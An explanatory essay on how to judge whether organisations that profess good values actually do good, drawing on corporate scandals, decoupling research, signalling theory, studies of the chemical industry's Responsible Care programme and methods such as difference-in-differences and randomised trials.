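# Do organisations that profess good values do good, and how can anyone tell?

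## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Many organisations say that good values guide them. Companies publish value statements, charities have missions, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) promise to build it safely and for everyone's benefit. An organisation's stated values are what it says it cares about in such documents and speeches. Customers, donors, employees and governments may rely on them, so it matters whether organisations that profess good values do more good than those that don't.

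Value statements used to be rare. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, Johnson & Johnson's credo was a novelty when its chief executive wrote it down in 1943. In the magazine's study of nearly 700 large companies, more than 80% published official values on their websites. Integrity was the most common value, listed by 65% of companies.

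Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both listed ethics or integrity among their core values in the years before their scandals, and Boeing listed integrity, quality and safety. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, thousands of employees provided millions of accounts or products without customers' consent or under false pretences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and prosecutors accused the company of misleading regulators about a flight-control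 system linked to the crashes. A judge dismissed the charge without a conviction in November 2025, under a deal in which Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, and an appeals court refused to revive it in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

### Why a few scandals settle little

These cases refute the claim that a company which lists integrity as a value will always act with it, but hardly anyone believes that. The cases do not show whether such companies behave better than others on average.

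Suppose that 65% of large companies list integrity as a value and that listing it has nothing to do with how they behave. Three companies drawn at random would then all list it about 27% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). Writers pick these three because their conduct contrasts embarrassingly with their value statements, rather than at random.

A fair test would also count the companies that list integrity and have no scandal, and then count the companies with and without scandals among those that don't list it. Suppose 5 of 100 companies that list integrity have a scandal within ten years, compared with 10 of 100 that don't list it. The companies that list integrity would be half as likely to have a scandal, but a journalist could still write an article about the five that did and call them hypocrites. Stories about admirable companies with fine value statements also leave out the companies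 needed for comparison.

### Three links in the claim

The claim that organisations with good stated values reliably do good contains three links, and each can fail separately.

One link runs from an organisation's stated values to its conduct, as seen in its decisions, spending, compliance records and products. This link failed at Wells Fargo. In its 2012 Vision and Values statement, the bank wrote, "We start with what the customer needs". Meanwhile, its retail division set unrealistic sales targets, and thousands of employees responded with fraud, identity theft and false records. Some changed customers' contact details to stop the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them. Wells Fargo admitted in its settlement that the division's top managers knew about such practices as early as 2002. It also admitted that the division's leaders played the problem down to the bank's wider management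 and board, so the people who approved the statement may not have known how false it was.

An organisation can do what it promised without achieving the intended outcome, meaning a change in the lives of the people affected. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including local training. Many years later, these efforts had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

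The word "reliably" adds a claim about how often good results follow, and compared with whom. Athanasopoulou and colleagues studied two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, all large multinationals under similar outside pressure to act responsibly. All four put social and environmental programmes into practice, but the programmes largely achieved their aims at only two. Someone who had studied only those two would have concluded that such programmes work. The study doesn't establish a success rate of 50%, because four companies are far too few and the researchers judged success from the perceptions of managers and intended beneficiaries.

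### Terms for weighing the evidence

Organisations tend to report activities, such as holding a training session on a cocoa farm or publishing a policy against child labour. Activities are easier to count than outcomes, such as a child going to school instead of working.

To credit an organisation with an outcome, we need to know what would have happened without the organisation, or without the particular act (the counterfactual). If a rise in cocoa prices would have taken children out of the fields anyway, the programme deserves no credit for the fall in child labour. It also follows that if child labour would otherwise have doubled, a programme that kept it level did a lot of good. A disappointing trend is therefore weaker evidence against Nestlé than it looks.

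Comparing organisations with each other raises a different problem, because the groups may already have differed before they made the claim, or took the form, being studied. Such a difference is called a selection effect. In the MIT Sloan Management Review study, every construction and engineering company listed integrity among its values, while fewer than 20% of internet companies did. Comparing injuries at companies that do and don't list integrity would therefore partly mean comparing building sites with offices, and the first group would look more dangerous for reasons unrelated to integrity.

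An estimate of whether an organisation will turn out well starts with the base rate, which is how often organisations of its kind do. If 30% of programmes of some type achieve their aim, a new programme of that type starts with roughly a 30% chance, however moving its mission is.

Evidence then moves that estimate up or down, and the likelihood ratio measures how far. It is how often a piece of evidence appears among organisations that do good, divided by how often it appears among the rest:

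likelihood ratio = P(evidence | organisation does good) ÷ P(evidence | organisation does not)

Here P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". A ratio well above 1 favours the organisation, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence can't help distinguish good organisations from bad ones, because both produce it equally often. All the construction and engineering companies in the study listed integrity, so listing it had a ratio of 1 among them.

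### What people profess and what they act on

Much of the vocabulary for the gap between words and conduct comes from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two American scholars of organisational learning. They distinguished people's espoused theory, the account they give of how they act, from their theory-in-use, the rules that would explain what they actually do. *Not Walking the Talk?* (Minbaeva, Rabbiosi and Stahl, 2018) applies the distinction to companies, contrasting the espoused values in mission statements and codes of conduct with the lived values that employees have made their own and act on.

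An outsider can read an organisation's espoused theory on its website, but its theory-in-use has to be inferred, best of all from a decision in which two aims conflicted. Volkswagen's engineers found that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits and attract enough buyers. Those in charge kept the sales plan and cheated on the test. When the company later pleaded guilty, a spokeswoman said that the misconduct "went against all of the values Volkswagen holds so dear", as The Local reported. She may well have meant it, and her statement accurately described the espoused theory. But the scheme had run for nearly ten years, long enough to call it the theory-in-use of the people who ran it.

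### Decoupling

Gaps like this can last, even though employees may complain and outsiders may notice. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They began with an organisation's formal structure, which includes its departments, programmes, goals and policies. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations adopt such structures to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt them because society expects it. A company that sets up a safety programme looks responsible, whether or not the programme makes anyone safer, and looking responsible brings it legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival.

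The expected structure can get in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders demand incompatible things. An organisation that ignored the demands would lose support, and one that openly admitted its policies don't suit its work would lose legitimacy. So it keeps the policies, lets staff do the work as they see fit, and avoids inspecting the results too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They saw activities take the place of outcomes in the process, writing that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". The term now covers any lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and its intended results.

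They expected decoupling to be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in court, but they would struggle to do the same with a high school graduate. Volkswagen complicates the car example. Regulators inspected its cars, but under laboratory conditions that the software could detect. The discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions came to light in 2014, after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road.

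In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied the gap between policy and practice in large American corporations over six years. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check. One accepted way to do so was to announce a stock repurchase programme, a plan to buy back the company's own shares. Some companies bought the shares, while others formally adopted a programme but left it largely symbolic. The gap is unusually easy to measure in this case because a researcher can compare the purchases a company announced with those it made, which isn't possible for a professed value such as "respect".

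A gap between a company's policy and its practice is good evidence about its conduct but much weaker evidence about whether it meant what it said. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, interviewed 359 people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure let practice diverge from policy for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without being planned.

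Most researchers had looked only at the gap between policy and practice until Bromley and Powell (2012) argued, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, that this focus hid a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy fails to bring about the intended result. Nestlé's monitoring system is an example, whereas Wells Fargo's talk of customers' needs is an example of policy–practice decoupling. Bromley and Powell link the rise of means–ends decoupling to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to follow their policies even when nobody knows whether those policies work. They expect such organisations to grow more complex, to reform themselves perpetually, and often to divert resources from their core goals to monitoring and evaluation.

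The two gaps need different checks. An auditor who visits the factory can find out whether the company follows its policy, but could still give a perfect score to a programme that helps nobody. A company that passes may also have less reason to ask whether the programme works.

### The case for expecting stated values to matter, and the case against

One argument for stated values is that they can guide decisions that no contract or rulebook covers. IBM's chief executive Samuel Palmisano, whom Minbaeva and colleagues quote, had nearly a third of a million employees in 170 countries and thought that neither organisational structure nor management orders could steer them all. He called values "a touchstone for decentralized decision making". Another argument is that values may change who works for an organisation. One in five companies in the MIT Sloan Management Review study published its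 values in the recruitment section of its website, presumably to attract people who share them. If this works, staff will act on those values without anyone telling them to. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest mostly on what companies say about themselves.

Stated values also give critics a standard. After a cabin panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, shareholders sued Boeing, alleging that it had overstated its commitment to safe aircraft. They would have had less basis for a claim against a company that had never professed such a commitment. The standard has limits in court. According to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026), an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that the case could not continue as a class action, in which shareholders sue together as one group. Employees can be critics too. Minbaeva and colleagues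 argue that staff treat espoused values partly as promises. Across 1,760 work groups in one multinational's foreign subsidiaries, they found less emotional commitment to the company where groups saw a gap between the values and daily life. Even Meyer and Rowan, who were sceptical of ceremony, thought that public displays of good faith commit staff to making things work behind the scenes.

The case against treating a value statement as evidence is that it costs almost nothing to publish (economists call this cheap talk) and can bring trust, recruits and customers. Those rewards attract careless and dishonest organisations as much as sincere ones, so all of them will publish much the same statement, and its likelihood ratio will be close to 1. If Meyer and Rowan are also right that legitimacy comes from having the right policies, whatever their results, an organisation that measures its results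 takes a risk for little reward. Outsiders will then have the least information about the organisations that depend most on trust.

Whether a stated value affects what an organisation does depends largely on whether breaking it would harm the organisation. If employees would leave, customers could check or a court would hear a complaint, the people who made the statement can have a reason to keep to it. When the value is vague and nobody can measure results in the field, I think the case against such an effect is stronger.

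### The order of the steps

Anyone who judges an organisation should decide what counts as success before looking at its results. Otherwise, they can always find some measure on which a favourite does well. The temptation to do this is greatest with organisations whose values they share, so those organisations should face the same questions as the rest.

1. Read what the organisation has promised and pick out the commitments, the statements specific enough that an outsider could later say whether the organisation kept them.
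2. Choose the outcomes that matter, the organisations to compare it with and the data to use, before looking at how it did.
3. Look up how organisations of the same kind have turned out in earlier research, which gives a base rate.
4. Compare the organisation's conduct with its commitments, above all on the occasions when keeping one was expensive.
5. Estimate what changed in people's lives because of the organisation, against the counterfactual.
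6. Start from the base rate and adjust it for each piece of evidence, giving the most weight to evidence that organisations doing harm would rarely produce.

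## Reading a statement of values for what it commits an organisation to

Most sentences in a value statement don't require anyone to do anything in particular, so nobody can violate them. A reader can find the few that do require something specific by asking the same seven questions about each sentence.

1. Who must act? A named officer can fail at a duty, whereas "we" usually can't.
2. What must they do? "Publish", "stop" and "pay" are actions. "Value", "strive" and "care" are not.
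3. At what threshold must they do it? Without a number or a described event, the organisation decides for itself when the duty applies.
4. By when?
5. Who can see whether they did it?
6. What follows a breach?
7. Who may amend or override the promise?

Suppose a delivery company writes, "We care deeply about the safety of our drivers." That sentence doesn't commit the company to any particular action. The company could instead write that from 1 January depot managers will let no driver work more than ten hours a day, and that drivers will get triple pay for any hours over the limit. It could add that an outside auditor will publish the time records every quarter, and that only the board may change the limit, after 90 days' notice. An outsider could then use the records to tell whether the company had broken its promise.

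Sentences in real statements of values seldom answer all seven questions, and the gaps show where the organisation could avoid its commitment. Even if a promise has a number and a date, readers must take the organisation's word that it was kept if nobody outside can see the results. A promise that managers can change at any time without telling anyone commits the organisation to very little.

### Johnson & Johnson's credo

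Johnson & Johnson's credo is more specific than most value statements because it ranks the people the company serves. It calls the patients, doctors, nurses, parents and others who use the company's products its "first responsibility". Employees and communities come next. Stockholders come last, on the theory that they will earn a fair return if the company looks after everyone else. By contrast, the chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement committed themselves to all stakeholders without ranking them.

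Even so, the sentence about the first responsibility answers few of the questions. It commits "we", meaning the whole company, to putting customers first, but it sets no deadline and no threshold for how much harm, or how strong a suspicion of harm, should lead to a warning or a recall. Outsiders can't watch managers weigh customers against profits, no penalty follows if managers get the order wrong, and the company can rewrite the text when it likes, as it has several times since 1943. The sentence does rank customers above stockholders, but outsiders can check that ranking only when the two groups' interests visibly conflict.

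Johnson & Johnson's duties to its customers and its shareholders seemed to conflict in the autumn of 1982, when seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. A Johnson & Johnson subsidiary made the painkiller, and investigators believed the tampering happened after the capsules had left the factory. The company first recalled particular batches, then withdrew about 31 million bottles across the United States at a cost of more than $100 million. Its chief executive, James Burke, credited the company's credo with guiding the decision.

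The credo put customers first, so it ruled out knowingly keeping possibly poisoned capsules on sale to save money. But it left open whether to recall the suspect batches, every bottle in Chicago or every bottle in the country. All the known deaths were in one area, so a manager could have defended any of the three. The recall is also weaker evidence of good values than its cost suggests, because a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Chicago's mayor had already told shops to take Tylenol off their shelves, frightened customers had stopped buying it, and the brand won back most of its market within about a year.

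The vagueness may have helped here, since hardly any rulebook in 1981 would have had an entry for cyanide in painkillers.

The later talc litigation concerns a risk that a precise pledge could have covered. Tens of thousands of people have sued Johnson & Johnson, alleging that its talc-based powders contained asbestos and gave them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Reuters reported in 2018 that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc, and that the company had not told regulators or the public. Johnson & Johnson called the article false and one-sided, and maintains that its powder was safe, contained no asbestos and does not cause cancer. A Missouri jury awarded 22 plaintiffs $4.69 billion in 2018, which an appeals court later cut to about $2.1 billion, while other juries have sided with the company.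 Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020, and worldwide in 2023, without conceding that it was dangerous.

Managers who knew about asbestos and kept quiet broke the credo's order of priorities if the plaintiffs are right, but broke no part of the credo if the company is right. An outsider can't use the credo to decide between the two accounts, because it left managers to judge how much evidence of contamination should trigger a warning.

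Suppose the company had instead promised in 1971 to send regulators every positive test for asbestos within 30 days, whatever it thought of the result. An outsider with access to the laboratory results could check whether the company had kept that promise by comparing them with the regulators' files, without having to settle whether the powder caused cancer.

### Why free statements carry little information

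Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a free statement when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and their interests differ. Their main example can be recast as a question of trust. In that version, an organisation's true quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Readers want to trust the organisation exactly as much as it deserves, while the organisation wants slightly more trust, say 0.1 more.

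Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and an organisation wants readers to rate it 0.1 above its true quality. If readers believed exact claims, an organisation of quality 0.5 would claim 0.6. Readers would expect this and discount the claim, so exact claims would stop working. Vague claims can still be credible, but the most they can convey is whether quality is below or above 0.3. Readers respond with the midpoint of each range, which is 0.15 for the lower and 0.65 for the higher. An organisation at exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two claims. Organisations below 0.3 prefer the lower claim, and those above it prefer the higher one. As the gap between an organisation's true quality and the rating it wants grows, the dividing line moves towards 0. Once the gap reaches 0.25, claims alone convey nothing.

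Many companies and charities want as much trust as they can get, whether or not they deserve it, so readers can't judge their quality from statements that are easy to make whether or not they are true. Such statements are still useful when the organisation has no reason to mislead. For example, patients can believe a hospital that tells them which entrance to use.

Sincere organisations also lose out when outsiders can't check their claims. In *Green Clubs*, Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) modelled an industry in which consumers would pay more for cleaner production but can't observe how firms make their goods. Cleaner production costs more, and without a certifier no firm can credibly claim to use it. So every firm uses the dirty method, although firms and consumers would both gain if firms could prove they used the clean one.

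### When a costly act separates the sincere from the rest

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how education can show employers which applicants are likely to be productive when they can't see this directly. If education is easier for able people, they can get so much of it that others won't find it worth copying them. Education can then set able applicants apart even if it teaches them nothing useful.

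A signal of good values works only if it is harder for a dishonest organisation to send than for an honest one. An advertising campaign about integrity doesn't meet this condition, however expensive it is, because a dishonest company can buy the same campaign at the same price.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 10 to any organisation, and that signing a pledge costs a sincere one 4 in record-keeping and auditor's fees. An insincere organisation pays the same 4, but also runs a 50% risk of being caught by the auditor, which would cost it 20. Its expected cost is therefore 14 (4 + 0.5 × 20), more than the trust is worth.

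| | Sincere | Insincere, 50% risk of getting caught | Insincere, 20% risk of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being trusted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the pledge | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Gain from signing | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Under the strict audit only sincere organisations sign, so readers can rely on the pledge. If the auditor visits less often and the risk falls to 20%, the cost to an insincere organisation drops to 8 (4 + 0.2 × 20). It now gains 2 by signing, so everyone signs. The pledge's likelihood ratio falls to 1, even though its text hasn't changed.

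Readers may notice and become more suspicious. Suppose that half of all organisations are sincere, and that the value of being trusted is 10 multiplied by the share of signers who are sincere. If everyone signed, trust would be worth only 5, so some insincere organisations would stop signing. The balance settles when a quarter of insincere organisations sign. Then 80% of signers are sincere, trust is worth 8, and an insincere organisation does equally well whether or not it signs. The pledge has a likelihood ratio of 4, because 100% of sincere organisations sign and 25% of insincere ones do, so it is useful evidence of sincerity but no longer proof. Sincere organisations also gain less from signing, 4 instead of 6.

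### Responsible Care, a pledge with little risk of getting caught

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. According to Nash, who surveyed codes of this kind, they emerged only in industries that citizens and governments saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. An industry's decision to write a code may therefore be a sign that it has a poor reputation.

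Responsible Care was far more detailed than a credo. All members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. But King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that these practices covered what companies put in, such as programmes and specialist staff, and set no levels for what came out of their plants. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company chose its own target, so using less paper in the office could have satisfied it.

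Checking and punishment were weaker still, so a company that signed without meaning it had little to fear. Companies graded their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive, and no outsider had to verify the grades. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for falling short. The law firm Crowell & Moring says trade associations often take great care that nobody can use a voluntary standard against their members, and gives Responsible Care as an example.

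King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Since large plants pollute more, they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

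Companies that polluted more than expected and companies in dirtier lines of business were more likely to be members. Members did not clean up faster than non-members either. In the company-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A typical member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large cut in pollution since joining, even though companies that never joined were doing at least as well.

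The evidence that joining made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox measured each company's emissions relative to its industry, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

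### Would expulsion or outside checks have helped?

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association schemes, using a sample of over 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in Lenox's *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier firms tended to join at least one scheme, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, while the less successful schemes had no such history.

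Spence's reasoning predicts this pattern, because a firm that makes a false pledge has more to lose when it faces a real threat of expulsion. But there were only four schemes, and they differed in other ways too. Lenox speculates that expulsion is the cause. The comparison also covers only which firms joined, so we can't use it to judge whether the threat of expulsion made members cleaner.

The American nuclear power industry provides some further support for the idea. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could call on a government regulator with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, though the nuclear industry also had fewer companies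 and less competition than the chemical industry.

Later studies of Responsible Care linked membership to more pollution but fewer accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, but only 0.66 when they used a second method that matched members with similar non-members.

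Both methods show a benefit from the programme, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method. The contrast with pollution may be because an accident damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm neighbours who may never notice them. If so, members had their own reasons to follow the safety codes.

The trade association eventually strengthened the checks. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. If weak checking had been the main problem, results should have improved after that.

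Two studies compared members' plants with other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but the results would also fit means–ends decoupling, with management systems in good order and plants emitting as much as before.

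In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists what effective self-regulation schemes tend to share. They draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, give members a forum for changing the rules, and have clear and impartial checks, which are the only one of these features that certification supplies.

### Telling learning from retreat

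Organisations need to be able to change their pledges because a precise pledge can be wrong. A chemical company that promised to phase out a solvent by a fixed date might discover that the substitute is more toxic, and its neighbours would then be worse off if it kept its word. If critics treat every change as a betrayal, organisations also have a reason to go back to vague promises. But an organisation that wants to escape a pledge will probably say that it is changing the pledge because of something it has learned.

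Four signs help to tell the two apart: whether the organisation gave notice, stated its reasons, replaced the old pledge with something equivalent, and acted before the pledge began to bind. A pledge binds when keeping it means doing something the organisation would rather not do.

Suppose the delivery company finds from its accident records that its drivers are in danger mostly at night. In March, a quiet month when no depot is near the ten-hour limit, the board publishes the records and announces that from July the limit will be eleven hours by day and eight at night. Drivers have time to object, outsiders can check the board's argument against the data, and the new limit seems to protect drivers at least as well as the old one.

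Suppose the company instead suspends the limit on 18 December, when parcels are piling up, and says that it needs flexibility to serve its customers and that drivers' welfare remains a priority. The drivers have lost their protection in the week they were most likely to need it, and they can't answer any of the seven questions from the assurance they got in exchange.

Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. Any organisation can write down reasons, and giving notice is easy if nobody can stop the change. An equivalent replacement is harder to fake, because a reader can apply the seven questions to both the old and new texts and compare the answers. Timing deserves the most weight, whether the organisation is a delivery company or an AI developer amending its safety policy. If organisations can drop a pledge whenever it becomes a burden, an insincere one in the invented example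 pays only the 4 for records and audits, the same as a sincere one, and readers can no longer use the pledge to tell them apart.

The timing of an exception can mislead, since some flaws in a pledge only come to light when it first restricts what the company does. If a company has pledged to limit shifts to ten hours, a snowstorm might leave a driver an hour from home when the shift ends, and no sensible manager would order the driver to stop there. The company can prepare by writing the exception into the pledge, including who may override the limit, on what grounds, and how soon they must publish what they did. An exception that managers invent on the night deserves more suspicion.

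By these signs, the changes to Responsible Care after 2002 look more like learning than retreat. Industry leaders had already publicly admitted that its performance was disappointing, the new version added outside checks, and the association had no record of expelling members, so weakening the rules would not have spared them a penalty they had reason to expect. But the studies of certification found no measurable improvement in emissions or accidents, so even a revision made in good faith may not help people living near the plants.

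## Choosing outcomes, comparisons and data

Researchers have disagreed about whether Responsible Care did any good, partly because some counted pollution and others counted accidents. Nobody can avoid choices like this, so it is best to make them at the start.

### What to decide in advance

Suppose some delivery companies sign a pledge to respect their drivers' legal rights on pay and hours, and we want to know whether the pledge helped.

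We should start by listing everyone the pledge might affect. A company could keep its pledge to its own drivers by handing the longest routes to subcontractors, whose drivers would then be worse off. If we looked only at the company's own staff, we would call that a success. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) raise a similar concern in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* about the health checks and fitness classes that many American employers offer. Low-paid employees were less likely to take part in the programme they studied, so if employers reward participants with cheaper insurance, unhealthy low-paid staff may end up paying more.

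Then we should choose outcomes, meaning things that happen to drivers, such as unpaid wages and illegally long shifts, rather than activities, such as the number of managers trained in labour law. The list should be short, because a long one will usually show an apparent effect by chance. Jones and colleagues examined 42 outcomes in the first year of their programme. At the usual statistical threshold, a programme with no effect would appear to affect about two of them (5% of 42). They therefore published their list in advance and adjusted their tests for the number of outcomes.

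We also need a comparison, such as delivery companies of similar size that didn't sign, and data the companies don't control, such as labour inspectors' records.

Finally, we should write down what result would count against the pledge. For example, we might say it has failed unless, within two years, violations per 1,000 staff fall by at least 1 more at signers than at non-signers. The study must be large enough to detect a difference of that size, or finding no difference will tell us little. Jones and colleagues found no effect on medical spending or absence from work, but their estimates were precise enough to rule out 84% of the 112 effects that earlier studies reported.

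### A worked example

These invented figures show labour violations per 1,000 staff before and after some companies signed the pledge.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Non-signers | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Gap between them | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Signers can truthfully announce that violations fell by 2, or 20%. Their drivers can use this to judge whether conditions have improved, assuming only that the counts are accurate. A critic can also truthfully reply that signers still have 3 more violations per 1,000 staff than non-signers, which is useful to a driver deciding where to apply.

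To estimate what the pledge itself changed, we subtract the non-signers' change from the signers' change: (8 − 10) − (5 − 7) = 0. This assumes that violations at the signers would also have fallen by 2 if they hadn't signed. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the signers had just hired many inexperienced managers and were heading for 11 violations, the pledge prevented 3. If they signed after an unusually bad year and would have dropped back to 7 anyway, the pledge added 1.

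Records from earlier years help to test the assumption. If the gap between the two groups stayed close to 3 for several years before the pledge, it is more plausible that they would have kept moving together without it. The result also depends on whether we expect equal changes in numbers or in percentages, so we should decide which before seeing the data. The non-signers' violations fell by 29%, and the same percentage fall would have taken the signers to about 7.1. Measured that way, the pledge added 0.9 violations.

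### What the main research designs can get wrong

Simple comparisons between people or organisations that joined something and those that didn't are open to selection effects. In the year before the wellness programme began, employees who later took part already had medical spending $1,384 lower than those who didn't. Someone comparing the two groups afterwards might have credited the programme with that existing difference. Comparing companies that did and didn't sign the Business Roundtable's statement has the same problem.

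Matching reduces the problem by pairing each signer with a non-signer of similar size, location and past record. But researchers can match only on what they have data about. Two companies may look identical in the data, but one may have signed because its chief executive cares about drivers.

Comparing each organisation before and after its pledge avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate the pledge's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Responsible Care would easily have passed such a test, because emissions were falling across the whole industry.

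The calculation that gave 0 in the worked example is called difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between the groups and any change that affects both equally, such as a new labour law. It can mislead if the groups' outcomes were already diverging, or if the pledge also affected non-signers. For example, non-signers might have treated their drivers better because they feared losing them to signers. The pledge would then have helped drivers at both kinds of company, but the estimate would still be 0.

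A randomised trial deals with selection by assigning people to groups at random. Jones and colleagues recruited 4,834 employees at the University of Illinois and randomly chose 3,300 who could join the wellness programme. The two groups were therefore alike on average, even in ways that nobody had measured. The researchers could also use the trial to check how well other methods work. When they compared participants with people who had declined to take part, adjusting for many background characteristics, participants appeared to cost $103.80 a month less. The estimate based on random assignment was $52.30 a month more, with a standard error of $59.40, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero but precise enough to rule out the apparent saving.

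A trial at one university doesn't show that every wellness programme fails, and researchers can't assign good values to companies at random. When random assignment is impossible, they sometimes look for an instrumental variable, something that makes an organisation more likely to join a programme but affects the outcome only through membership. In their study of Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of a company's other plants as their instrument. In their example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey would make joining the programme cost Dow less, so all its plants would be more likely to become members, but that pressure wouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

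The method fails if the instruments are linked to a plant's pollution other than through membership. For example, engineers in New Jersey might find a cheaper way to cut emissions and send it to their colleagues in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for such problems, but these can miss a flaw that all the instruments share. The choice of method mattered a great deal. In a working-paper version of the study, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to their size fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. Yet when the researchers used their instruments and compared similar plants, they found no reduction they could attribute to membership.

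### Who controls the data

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong answer if the figures are false. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but the plants choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

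Duflo and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 473 plants. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had an independent agency recheck a random 20% of readings without warning. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and their plants polluted less. The researchers made all the changes together, so the trial doesn't show which mattered most, but it does show that an outside auditor may offer little protection when the client can hire a more lenient one.

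The sources in this table run roughly from those that an organisation controls most to those that it controls least.

| Source | Who controls it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | The organisation | Whatever it doesn't look for or prefers not to publish |
| Ratings | The rater, often using the organisation's own disclosures | Harm that nobody disclosed |
| Employee reviews | Staff who choose to write them | The experience of other staff, and harm to outsiders |
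| Regulators' records | Inspectors and the law | Sites that nobody inspected, and harm that is legal |
| Court findings | Judges and juries | Cases that nobody brought or that the parties settled |
| Direct measurement | Whoever takes the measurement | Harm that is hard to measure, and conduct outside the test |

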